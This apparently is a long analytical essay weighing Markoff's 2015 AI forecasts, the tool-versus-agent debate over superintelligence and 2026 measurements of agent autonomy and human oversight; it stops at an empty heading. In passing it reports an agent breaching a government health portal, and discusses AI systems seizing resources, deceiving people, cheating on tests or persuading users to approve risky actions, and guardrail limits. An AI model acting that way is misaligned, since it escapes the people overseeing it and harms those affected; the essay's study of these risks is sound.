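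OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks its researchers gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models. In September the company had said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

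People still set the goals, plan the work, assign the tasks and supervise, so this isn't Good's chain of machines designing better machines, and in some ways it is closer to Engelbart's idea of augmentation. But machines now do parts of AI research on their own, and the agents' success rate doubled in seven months. Markoff's forecast hasn't strictly failed, but it is harder to defend today. His point about responsibility holds up better, because somebody at OpenAI decides to give the agents the work.

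### The four-year-old's car

Bishop's four-year-old daughter would be old enough to drive in 12 years, and he asked Markoff what the chances were that she would be riding in a fully autonomous vehicle by then. Markoff said "zero", admitting that his answer was controversial. He thought engineers still had too many rare situations to solve, and that regulation and liability would have to be dealt with after those. He made an exception for slow cars in limited areas, saying that Google's car might work on a campus, in a retirement community, or in a defined part of a city centre at no more than 25 miles an hour.

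The 12 years end in 2027, but the forecast has already failed. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Waymo operates only in certain places, but Markoff's exception for places such as retirement communities hardly covers it, because its cars also carried passengers on freeways until November 2026. Had he put the chance at ten per cent, the outcome could be put down to bad luck.

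Markoff's reasons have held up better than the figure he gave. In November, several Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway, and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Markoff had this sort of rare situation in mind. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country for the second time that year but kept its city service running.

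Markoff was also right about safety. He told PBS News Hour that robots have an easier problem than human drivers because they never get distracted. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

Markoff's forecast about drivers' jobs has proved much more accurate than his forecast about self-driving cars, which arrived sooner than he expected. He told Van Nuys in 2015 that about 3 million Americans made their living driving trucks and taxis, and that he expected no dramatic effect on them within a decade. If a full-time taxi driver gives 100 rides a week, Waymo's half a million weekly rides equal the work of about 5,000 drivers, so the technology has replaced few people so far.

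Markoff was just as cautious about employment in general. He ridiculed an Oxford study that put the chance of automating manicurists at 98 per cent. He pointed out that a coffee shop could already replace its baristas with machines, but doubted many customers would go there, because people go to coffee shops for human contact. He expected plenty of work for people throughout his lifetime.

This has held up so far. Unemployment in the United States was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). That is nothing like the sudden collapse that some forecasters described. However, hiring had stalled by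 November, and agents that can do a skilled person's day of work are very new, so the next ten years could easily be different.

### Awareness and danger

Bishop also asked whether machines would be sentient and self-aware by 2045. Markoff answered, "Absolutely zero". Nobody can judge that answer yet, because 2045 is 19 years away and there is no agreed test for telling a conscious machine from one that only talks as if it were conscious.

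The more serious problem is that Markoff assumed the danger depended on machines becoming self-aware. He began "Relax, the Terminator Is Far Away" by attributing to Musk, Hawking and Gates a fear of "self-aware machines out to do harm to the human race". He then quoted all three men, but none of the quotations mentions self-awareness. Musk talked about artificial intelligence and Hawking about "full artificial intelligence". In the *Harper's* excerpt, Markoff also explained "strong" AI as a self-aware machine with human or greater intelligence, as if the two had to arrive together. Bostrom defined superintelligence by how well it performs, so a machine with no inner life could qualify.

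Markoff told Van Nuys that it wasn't clear to him why machines smarter than us would decide to destroy us. He thought they were more likely to get bored and go off to do something more interesting, as the software does in the film *Her*. But boredom requires feelings, just as malice does. Bostrom worried about a machine that felt neither and would harm people because they were in the way of its goal. His worry would stand even if Markoff's scepticism about self-awareness turned out to be right.

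Oddly, Markoff saw that a weapon might be dangerous without being aware of anything, but he didn't extend the thought to a superintelligence. He told Van Nuys that machines that make decisions are different from machines that think as people do, and that the first kind was coming whether or not the second ever did. He said a landmine is an autonomous weapon, just "a really stupid" one. He was virtually certain that governments would put face recognition on aircraft to search for people on the ground, and he feared what a dictator could do with such machines. He called this about as close to the Terminator as anyone could get without self-awareness.

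He did extend it to the workplace. He told Robohub that autonomy was worth discussing there as well as in weapons, "whether autonomous machines are self-aware or not". For that reason he supported the Future of Life Institute, the organization through which Musk and others had raised the alarm, although he thought it had brought some of the Terminator headlines on itself. (One of them was his.)

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). People could see that something had gone wrong without knowing whether the agent was conscious. Brooks's advice to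 keep the door closed would not have helped, because the agent was a program without a body. Australia is now planning tougher rules for AI, which Markoff had called the obvious response ten years before.

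## Would keeping AI a tool for people answer the superintelligence argument?

Keeping AI a tool would remove the most important part of the superintelligence argument, a machine pursuing its own goals. But this works only if engineers can build a very capable tool without also building an agent, and if everyone able to build an agent decides not to. Researchers have argued about both conditions since at least 2012. Augmentation alone answers less of the argument, because it keeps people involved without limiting how powerful they and their machines become.

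### The argument in steps

The argument combines Good's reasoning about machines that design machines, from 1965, with Bostrom's reasoning about goals, from 2014:

1. People will eventually build a machine that is far better than any person at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks.
2. Such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, so machine intelligence might soon leave people far behind.
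3. A machine of almost any intelligence could have almost any final goal.
4. Whatever its final goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it keeps running, keeps the same goal, becomes cleverer and gains more resources.
5. Unless its makers choose the goal very carefully, a superintelligent machine will therefore probably act against people's interests, and they won't be able to stop it.

Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", in a passage that Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Bostrom explained why it might not be docile. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) illustrates the claim that intelligence and goals are independent with an agent as clever as Einstein that only wants to count the blades of grass in a yard.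 Even a kind-sounding goal could go wrong. Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong suggested that a machine told to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

The superintelligence argument depends on a system having capability and goals, but not consciousness or hatred. A "goal" here is a result that the system's choices tend to bring about, as a chess program's moves tend to bring about checkmate. Markoff was among those confused about this, and Vinge may have encouraged the confusion by putting computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent first on his list of routes to the singularity.

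The argument's weakest step is probably the claim that the explosion would be fast. Bostrom expressed a system's rate of improvement as the effort put into improving it, divided by the difficulty of improving it further. Progress could accelerate sharply at a "crossover point", when the system starts to supply most of the effort. Brundage collected several doubts about this. The economist Robin Hanson thought that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so one project could hardly improve all of them much faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology speeds it up. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, suspected that complexity might block further progress in AI.

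### Amplified people

A person with good enough tools could take the place of the machine in the first step. Vinge called this intelligence amplification, or IA, the same abbreviation Markoff used two decades later. Vinge thought it might be a much easier way to reach superhuman intelligence than AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any written intelligence test.

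Some of his proposals were modest. He wanted chess tournaments to admit teams of people and computers, and he wanted programs that take guidance from their users as well as giving them information. Others were much stranger, such as giving animal embryos access to simulated neural structures while their brains developed.

Vinge had hoped that amplification would be clearly safer than AI, but he gave up this hope while writing the essay. One of his informal reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create a "rather sinister elite". Vinge also noted that evolution has given people a deadly attitude to competition, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Augmentation would therefore replace the problem of giving a machine good goals with the more familiar but also unsolved problem of trusting whoever has the best machine.

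Bostrom considered similar routes to superintelligence, including brain–computer interfaces and networks of people and machines. He expected AI to reach it first because engineers can copy software, edit it and give it more memory, none of which they can easily do to a brain.

### A loop with people inside it

Engelbart's way of working was itself a loop of self-improvement, which he called "bootstrapping". His group used the oN-Line System to write and organize later versions of the same system, so each improvement also helped them make the next one.

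The effect of keeping people in such a loop depends on how much of the work they do. Suppose the first round of improvements takes 100 weeks, and people spend 20 of those weeks deciding what to build and checking that it works. If every round doubles the speed of the tools but people can't work any faster, the tools' part takes 80 weeks, then 40, 20 and 10, so the first four rounds take 100, 60, 40 and 30 weeks. No round can take less than 20 weeks, however fast the tools get.

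| Round | No human work | 20 weeks of human work | 50 weeks of human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 weeks | 100 weeks | 100 weeks |
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 75 |
| 3 | 25 | 40 | 62.5 |
| 4 | 12.5 | 30 | 56.3 |
| 10 | 0.2 | 20.2 | 50.1 |
| All ten rounds | 200 | 360 | 600 |

If no human work were needed, any number of rounds would fit into 200 weeks, which is the purest form of Good's explosion. Twenty weeks of human work per round would rule that out and slow the process, but the tools would still double in speed about every 20 weeks, a sixfold increase each year.

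Engelbart would have objected to the assumption that people can't speed up, because his research was meant to help them do so. If each round of tools also cut the human work by a tenth, any number of rounds would fit into 360 weeks, and there would again be an intelligence explosion, with people still involved. In practice, people probably need some minimum time to read and think. Further improvements might also get harder. If each doubling took the tools twice as much work as the last, every round would take 100 weeks, with or without people.

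### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

Another approach is to build a powerful machine that has no goals. Karnofsky (2012) proposed this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, where he explained why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped to run, wouldn't recommend Yudkowsky's institute to donors. The institute wanted to work out how to give a superintelligence goals in harmony with human ones. Karnofsky thought this was so difficult that switching the machine on would have a more than 90 per cent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the world's best-qualified people had approved the design.

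Karnofsky modelled his alternative on Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for the driver to use or ignore. He described tools and agents as programs that both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some result. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays the calculation in a form that people can understand. He pointed out that Watson had acted as an agent on *Jeopardy!*, but could have listed its best answers with a score beside each instead. If most programs keep the calculation separate from the action, programmers can leave the action out. Karnofsky expected such a tool to be extraordinarily useful, perhaps even for working out how to build a safe agent.

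He also answered some likely objections. A tool could improve itself for a fixed number of rounds and then stop. If it needed more data, it could specify what people should collect. Others had told him that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power quickly. He replied that anyone so reckless wouldn't use the institute's safety theories either, so the remedy was security measures to prevent the launch. This was a fair reply to the institute, but it implies that one group's decision to build tools doesn't protect it from another group's agent.

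Yudkowsky objected that displaying the calculation is much harder than it sounds. A chess computer's reason for moving a pawn may be a tree of billions of positions that nobody can read, so a program that explains itself has to choose a few things to tell the user. Its programmers must specify what makes one choice better than another, and a careless specification can be dangerous. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program reports that the case is hopeless. A patient who believes this and gives up will soon die, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

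He also doubted that giving advice is the natural way for software to work. A car's stability control makes corrections without waiting for the driver to agree, because the driver would be too slow. However, in the discussion below *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he allowed that a tool might be somewhat safer than an agent, and denied only that calling a system a tool makes its mathematics much easier to get right.

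Grace suggested a partial solution in *Superintelligence 16*, part of her notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book. Programmers could have the machine look for the plan that would work best if someone followed it, rather than the words most likely to make the user bring about a result. Making a bad plan sound attractive would then not raise its score, and a plan nobody would accept could still score highest. This seems to prevent deliberate persuasion, but a user could still miss a terrible side effect of a plan that was presented honestly.

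### Bostrom's oracles and tools

Bostrom compared several designs. An oracle only answers questions, a genie carries out a command and waits for the next, and a sovereign acts on its own to pursue long-range aims. According to Grace's earlier notes, *Superintelligence 15*, Bostrom thought each design could more or less imitate the others, so the choice affects how people control a machine more than what it could ultimately do. For instance, a genie can describe what it is about to do, and an oracle can supply a blueprint for someone else to build.

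In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated a tool as a system not designed to pursue goals, and he doubted that this was enough to make it safe. To solve a hard problem, a powerful tool would have to search a huge number of possible plans, and some of the most effective might involve seizing resources or deceiving people. It might even begin to carry out such a plan as part of the search. Bostrom suggested that an openly agent-like design could be easier to predict and understand. If engineers kept the machine's values separate from its beliefs, they would know where to look to inspect its final goals.

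*Tools want to become agents*, a short online post, gives a simpler version of the problem. A company might ask a tool for the best plan using everything the company owns, including the tool itself. The best plan may well be to connect the tool to the company's bank account and let it run things. The tool would not have to want this, because it could simply be the right answer to the question.

Bostrom also worried that even an oracle that worked perfectly would give immense power to whoever controlled it, and that they might not use it for the common good. A group with the only oracle could become the sinister elite Vinge described without amplifying their own brains.

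### Competition

Even if a safe tool is possible, people may not want to keep using it as one. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons. The first is economic: a person becomes the slowest part of the process. If human approval takes up half the time of each trading decision, even a perfect program can at most double the firm's speed. A rival firm that doesn't require human approval avoids this limit. The limit, known as Amdahl's law, also explains the table above, where 50 weeks of human work prevent any round from being more than twice as fast as the first.

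A partnership between people and computers can decline without anyone deciding to end it, as happened in chess. In the mixed tournaments that Vinge had wanted, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to check for blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among the computer's suggestions. By Gwern's account, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, decided more and more games from about 2007, and eventually people mostly just prepared opening moves. Clive Thompson's optimistic book about such partnerships came out in 2013, about six years after human mistakes began to decide more games.

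Chess is an unusually clear case because the rules define winning. In much other work, people have to decide what result they want as well as how to get it, and a better chess computer can't do that for them. But Gwern's argument doesn't require anyone to prefer autonomy for its own sake. A system administrator in the discussion of Karnofsky's post said he routinely wrote a program to answer a question and, once it was reliable, let it act with as little human input as possible so that he could do other work.

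Gwern's other reason is that agents learn better, because a system that can choose its own examples will learn more from each one than a system that has to accept whatever data people supply. AlphaGo became about as good as a professional by learning to predict human players' moves from records of their games. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and trying positions not in those records. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent must be at least as capable as the best tool.

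This second reason is less convincing as an argument about danger. Gwern counts many things as actions, including a program's choice of which part of a photograph to examine. A program can do that without being able to spend money or resist being switched off. AlphaGo took its actions on a simulated board. The evidence shows that some freedom to act helps machines learn, but not that they need freedom to act in the world.

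The economic argument has since gained plenty of support. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that superhuman performance may not strictly require an agent, but predicts that the systems with the greatest effect will be autonomous because of pressure to reduce human oversight.

### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, disputed the idea that the most useful AI would be a single agent. In 1993, Vinge had criticized Drexler's earlier proposal to confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers. He argued that a mind running a million times faster than those of the people confining it would find advice to give them that set it free. Drexler's 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described a system with no single agent to confine. It would be a large collection of services, each using limited resources to perform a limited task, such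 as translating a document or testing a piece of code.

Developing new services would be one of these tasks, so the collection could improve itself quickly. Drexler therefore accepted something like Good's explosion but thought it could happen across a whole industry, without a single machine pursuing its own goals for the world. Together, the services could do anything a superintelligent agent could. Gwern, who disagrees, summarizes the report as a case that narrow tools will win economically despite the advantages of agency.

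Companies often prefer a product that does one job predictably, but Drexler didn't try to show that nobody would connect the services to make an agent. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated". The services he described make a dangerous agent less necessary, but this helps only with people who wanted the services and not the agent.

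### Scientist AI

Bengio suspected in 2015 that AI progress might stall, but ten years later he was worried enough to propose a new kind of tool. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) described this tool, "Scientist AI", in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It would combine a model that generates theories to explain data with a program that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Engineers would train it to explain the world without rewarding it for changing anything.

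Bengio and colleagues wanted to use the Scientist AI in scientific research, including research on how to build smarter AI safely, and as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and the system would block the action if the risk was too high. They also expected the design to get safer with more computing power, because the training problem has one correct solution and extra computing should bring the machine closer to it. A more powerful agent, by contrast, may get better at cheating on its tests.

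A forecast can change what it forecasts, however, as *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) points out. Suppose that depositors trust an AI's estimate of the chance that their bank will fail. If it announces 5 per cent, they leave their money in and the chance stays at 5 per cent. If it announces 90 per cent, they rush to withdraw and the chance rises to 90 per cent. Both forecasts would be accurate, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the harmless one. Bengio and colleagues had anticipated this, and proposed asking for predictions about an imagined world where the AI doesn't exist or has no influence. That removes the incentive to make a forecast come true, but the prediction is about a slightly different world from the one its users live in, and the difference matters most when many people follow the advice.

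The guardrail has attracted a separate criticism. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) argues mathematically that a filter can't reliably block every harmful request to a more powerful system. If the Scientist AI were as capable as the system it was guarding, it would be unclear why anyone should use the untrusted system. Gwern would presumably answer that the untrusted system carries out tasks.

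Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a user could turn their machine into an agent by asking it how to achieve a goal, following its answer, reporting what happened and asking again. This requires no change to the machine, so they called for security measures and laws to prevent misuse. They also accepted that competition between companies and countries favours autonomous systems, and that only global coordination would solve this.

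Bengio has since put less weight on avoiding agents altogether. In an April 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, he described non-agentic AI as a possible first step toward safe agents. He later told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that his presentations had focused too much on predictors that don't act, and that his proposal was more compatible with agency than people had realized. He seems to care most about preserving honesty, with no hidden goals, and he hopes to build honest agents too.

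### Who acts, and whose work survives

The debate about tools and agents is about who acts. Markoff also asks who still has work to do, and a system can be safe by the standards of that debate and still do badly by his. A Scientist AI would form hypotheses and design experiments, which is a large part of what scientists do. A laboratory could keep one chemist to approve its suggestions and dismiss the other nine without any machine acting on its own. Drexler's services could likewise replace everyone in an office, with each service doing a small part of the work.

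An agent can also extend what a person can do, as McCarthy's imagined program for buying a sports car would have done for an ordinary buyer. The program would have been an agent whether or not it put a car salesman out of work.

Good raised both questions in a 1959 lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, six years before his better-known article. He predicted that after the explosion people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines, and it would "no longer be necessary for people to work". He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Even in the utopia, people would have nothing left to do in science or technology.

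## Did the split survive the arrival of AI agents?

The split survived as a way to describe how a person and a machine share a particular job, but not as a way to sort machines or their builders. Markoff could point to a search engine and a driverless car as products with different purposes. By 2026 the same AI model could assist a person or act on its own, depending on the software around it and what its user allowed.

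### How an agent works

The AI in a present-day agent is usually a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. It can't open a file or send an email by itself, so engineers put it inside an ordinary program that can. They give the model a goal and a list of *tools*, such as searching a folder, running code or loading a web page. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the surrounding program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads before choosing its next step. This repeats until the model writes that it has finished or writes a question for a person, or until somebody stops it.

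The surrounding program determines whether a request goes through immediately or waits for a person's approval, so the same model can be used in an assistant that requires approval or an agent that never requires it.

Fixing a software bug is a good example because it was the most common task people gave to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in November 2025. *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026) put it at 6 per cent of conversations on the Claude website and a tenth of requests from businesses' own software. Suppose an online shop deducts a discount twice whenever a customer changes the size of a jumper.

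The developer pastes the code that calculates the price into a chat window and describes the problem. The model points to a line that applies the discount a second time and writes a replacement. The developer decides whether the replacement is right, copies it into the shop's software and tests it.

An agent can work in the developer's copy of the software. To make a repair, it might ask to search for the word "discount", then to open two files, change a line and run the tests, waiting for approval each time. One test fails because the change has stopped gift vouchers from working, so the agent revises the line and asks again. The developer could instead let the same agent take all these steps without asking, and come back from a meeting to a finished repair.

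Markoff's split clearly classifies the chat window as augmentation, for the same reason that a route map is. An agent that asks before each step is a human-in-the-loop system. An agent left to work alone resembles the driverless car, which Markoff called pure AI, because the developer sets the goal and the machine decides how to reach it. But the two agents can be the same program with one setting changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software, asks for approval of each action by default, and users can turn this off. It would be odd to say that doing so moves the program from Engelbart's tradition to McCarthy's.

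Markoff's other tests don't distinguish these cases. In each one, the designers want to help the developer, and any of these arrangements might let the shop manage with fewer developers.

In each of them, the developer at least chose which bug to fix. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, the software engineer Addy Osmani describes systems in which an "orchestrator" program turns a whole list of outstanding problems into continuous work for several agents. A person steps in only when something fails, which he calls "management by exception". An orchestrator takes over much of the selecting and some of the supervising that Engelbart seems to have reserved for people.

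### Schemes with degrees

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation long before chatbots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely operated vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects. Engineers could not yet build fully autonomous robots, so the sensible course was to give the operator modest computer aids and leave the planning to people, at least at first.

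Their scale has ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a few, and at level 4 just one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, at level 8 it tells them only if asked, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person. Repairing the shop's discount would be at about level 4 in the chat window, at level 5 with an agent that asks for approval, and at level 7 with an agent that reports when it has finished.

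Ben Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, called this list "mind-limiting" because every step up in automation on it is also a step down in human control. (Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than he expected.) Shneiderman, whose objection to autonomous systems Markoff had cited, measured automation and control separately. A modern camera automates a great deal, but the photographer still controls the picture. A piano has little automation and leaves nearly everything to the player. An airbag is highly automatic and rightly gives the driver no control, because there is no time for any.

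The landmine, Markoff's example of a stupid autonomous weapon, shows what the second axis adds. Shneiderman grouped it with mousetraps as a device with little automation and little human control. In his scheme, a landmine is dangerous because nobody controls it, even though its mechanism is simple.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, treats Shneiderman's work as the fullest modern statement of Engelbart's vision. But Shneiderman differed from Markoff, who admired Siri because it behaved like a partner. Shneiderman wrote that computers are not teammates or collaborators, and he thought designers would do better once they stopped imagining them that way.

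Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, built a scale for agents around what the user does. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers have designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. Here are their five levels, applied to the shop's bug:

| Level | The user's role | Fixing the discount |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The developer runs the search for the bug and asks for help with particular lines. |
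| 2 | Collaborator | Developer and agent divide the work, and the developer can take over the agent's share. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent does the work but asks for the developer's views along the way. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent asks only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as changing the live shop. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the developer can read a log or use an emergency off-switch. |

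Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They described how an agent with the same model, tools and request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI, would behave at each of the five levels. This thought experiment shows that the makers of a capable model don't have to choose level 5, but it doesn't show that all five versions would do the job equally well.

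They also separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends partly on an agent's tools. A program that does sums all day without supervision has high autonomy but can hardly affect anything. An agent with access to a company's bank account and email has a lot of agency even if it consults its user constantly. Markoff's split does not make this distinction, which matters a good deal for safety.

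The difference between neighbouring levels can also be slight in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own once a user has clicked "approve" is about as risky as one that doesn't need the click. They worry that some users will approve actions without paying attention, and that agents might gradually persuade these users to approve risky ones.

There is no standard scale of agent autonomy yet. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several, including one in which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2, giving advice when a person asks for it. Feng and colleagues use the same word for the user at level 3, where the AI does most of the work. *Defining AI Agents* also says that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. That is plausible if "fully autonomous" means level 5, where users can't give any instructions along the way, but many agents already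 work for long stretches with nobody watching.

### Counting augmentation and automation

Markoff had to judge from examples whether people were using computers as aids or replacements. Since early 2025 Anthropic has tried to measure this in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. On the Index's page, Anthropic describes the question as whether people prefer to collaborate with Claude or delegate to it.

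The Index sorts conversations into five patterns. Two count as automation. In "directive" conversations, the user hands over a task and Claude completes it with little discussion. In "feedback loops", the user also sends back simple corrections. In the other three, which count as augmentation, the user works on a task with Claude over several rounds, asks it to explain something, or gets its opinion on their own work.

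In January 2025, augmentation accounted for 56 per cent of conversations on the Claude website and automation for 41 per cent. By August automation led by 49 per cent to 47, and directive conversations had risen from 27 per cent to 39. Augmentation led again in November, by 52 per cent to 45, interrupting what had looked like the start of a steady move towards delegation. In February 2026, the date of the newest figure, augmentation was at 53 per cent, according to the marketing news site PPC Land.

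Anthropic's September 2025 report found automation in 77 per cent of uses by businesses that connect their own software to Claude, compared with about half of uses on the website. This difference is to be expected, since a program that sends Claude a thousand invoices has no person there to discuss them.

Anthropic's March 2026 report says that the automated share of this business traffic then "decreased sharply". PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how the workflows appear in the classification. Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic, and it splits one coding job into many small requests, which the Index labels separately. The fall may therefore be weak evidence that businesses had become more collaborative. Coding has also been moving from the website to more automated tools, so delegation could have grown a lot overall even if the split on the website stayed steady.

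Anthropic's June 2026 report offers a better test of whether the model or the product makes the difference. It rates how much Claude decides for itself in each conversation on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in Anthropic's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office tasks. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the work within the same kinds of task. For blog posts, for instance, the typical chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had one instruction from a person.

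Among conversations with the same mid-range model, Claude Code was still 0.26 points higher, so its users' more frequent choice of the most powerful models doesn't fully explain the gap. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. The difference doesn't come from two kinds of AI, but some of it may come from who chose each product and what they wanted that day.

The June report also shows that the categories are hard to separate. It gives "translate this document" as an example of an automated request, in which the user does very little. Yet translations are among the outputs for which Claude has the least autonomy, because the original text determines most of the answer. Someone who uses Claude to read a paper in Japanese has also gained an ability, which Markoff would surely have called augmentation.

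The method has other limits. Claude classifies the conversations, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers can't read them to check its work. The data cover only one company's customers. A conversation about a haiku counts as much as one that produces a business plan. The data also don't show what happens after a conversation ends, such as whether a lawyer rewrites every sentence of an "automated" draft or signs it without reading it.

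### How long agents run, and who stops them

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Half of these stretches lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat as new users arrived. Those figures are already old for this field. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had spent 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem.

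People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. Newcomers let it act without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns versus 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

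That is probably part of it, but an interruption isn't always supervision. Anthropic sorted interruptions by reason and found that 32 per cent supplied a correction or missing technical context, 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came because the user had enough help to carry on alone.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the hardest tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous, in addition to providing an approval button. This is a modern example of engineers designing people into a system, as Markoff wanted.

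In requests from businesses' software, 73 per cent of actions appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. A human appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of actions for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for the most complex. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. If an agent takes 400 actions and each approval takes ten seconds, approving them all takes more than an hour. Each action was assessed in isolation, so the figures may miss later human checks, and they don't measure how carefully anyone checked.

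Anthropic thinks its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites tests by the research organization METR, in which one of its models had a 50 per cent chance of completing tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. But that success rate is a poor reason to stop checking the models' work, and Anthropic acknowledges that METR's tests and its own measurements aren't directly comparable.

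Time for checking is running short anyway. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour employees worked. An employee who did nothing but supervise would have ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees have responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, work that Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work".

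Agents pose a difficulty for Shneiderman's scheme because more automation tends to use up the attention that control requires. His two axes, automation and human control, are therefore less independent than they look. A photographer can see at a glance whether a picture has come out well, so the camera's automation takes away very little control. A developer who receives 2,000 lines of new code can also reject it, but has to spend an afternoon reading it or take it on trust. A good set of tests helps, because it lets the developer check what the code does without reading every line. Much other work, such as writing a strategy or handling a complaint, has no test like that.

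### Dots

OpenAI's Dots, introduced in September 2026, are agents for people who may never write software. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026). A Dot looks like a small fuzzy character, and its owner can name it. It keeps working after the owner closes the chat. It can monitor a project and either suggest the next step or take it, and it asks for approval before sensitive actions.

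In December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and buy things through any accounts the user connects, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, and that the launch came less than a day after the company delayed the next version over safety concerns.

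Siri's founders had wanted to build something very like this. A Dot counts as augmentation under the test that Markoff applied to Siri, because its designers mean it to help its user. But if it rearranges its owner's trip overnight, it counts as autonomous AI under the test he applied to the driverless car. In 2015 a phone assistant did so little on its own that nobody was likely to notice that the two tests conflicted.

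The scale of Feng and colleagues handles Dots better. A Dot that waits for permission to pay a bill is at level 4, but it is closer to level 1 when it only suggests a next step and leaves the rest to its owner. Its level can change several times in a day, so a single label for the product would be misleading. The scale also draws attention to the practical problem of how an agent can tell which actions are consequential. Even moving a lunch appointment can be consequential if the owner had been trying to meet the other person for a year.

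### What is left of the split

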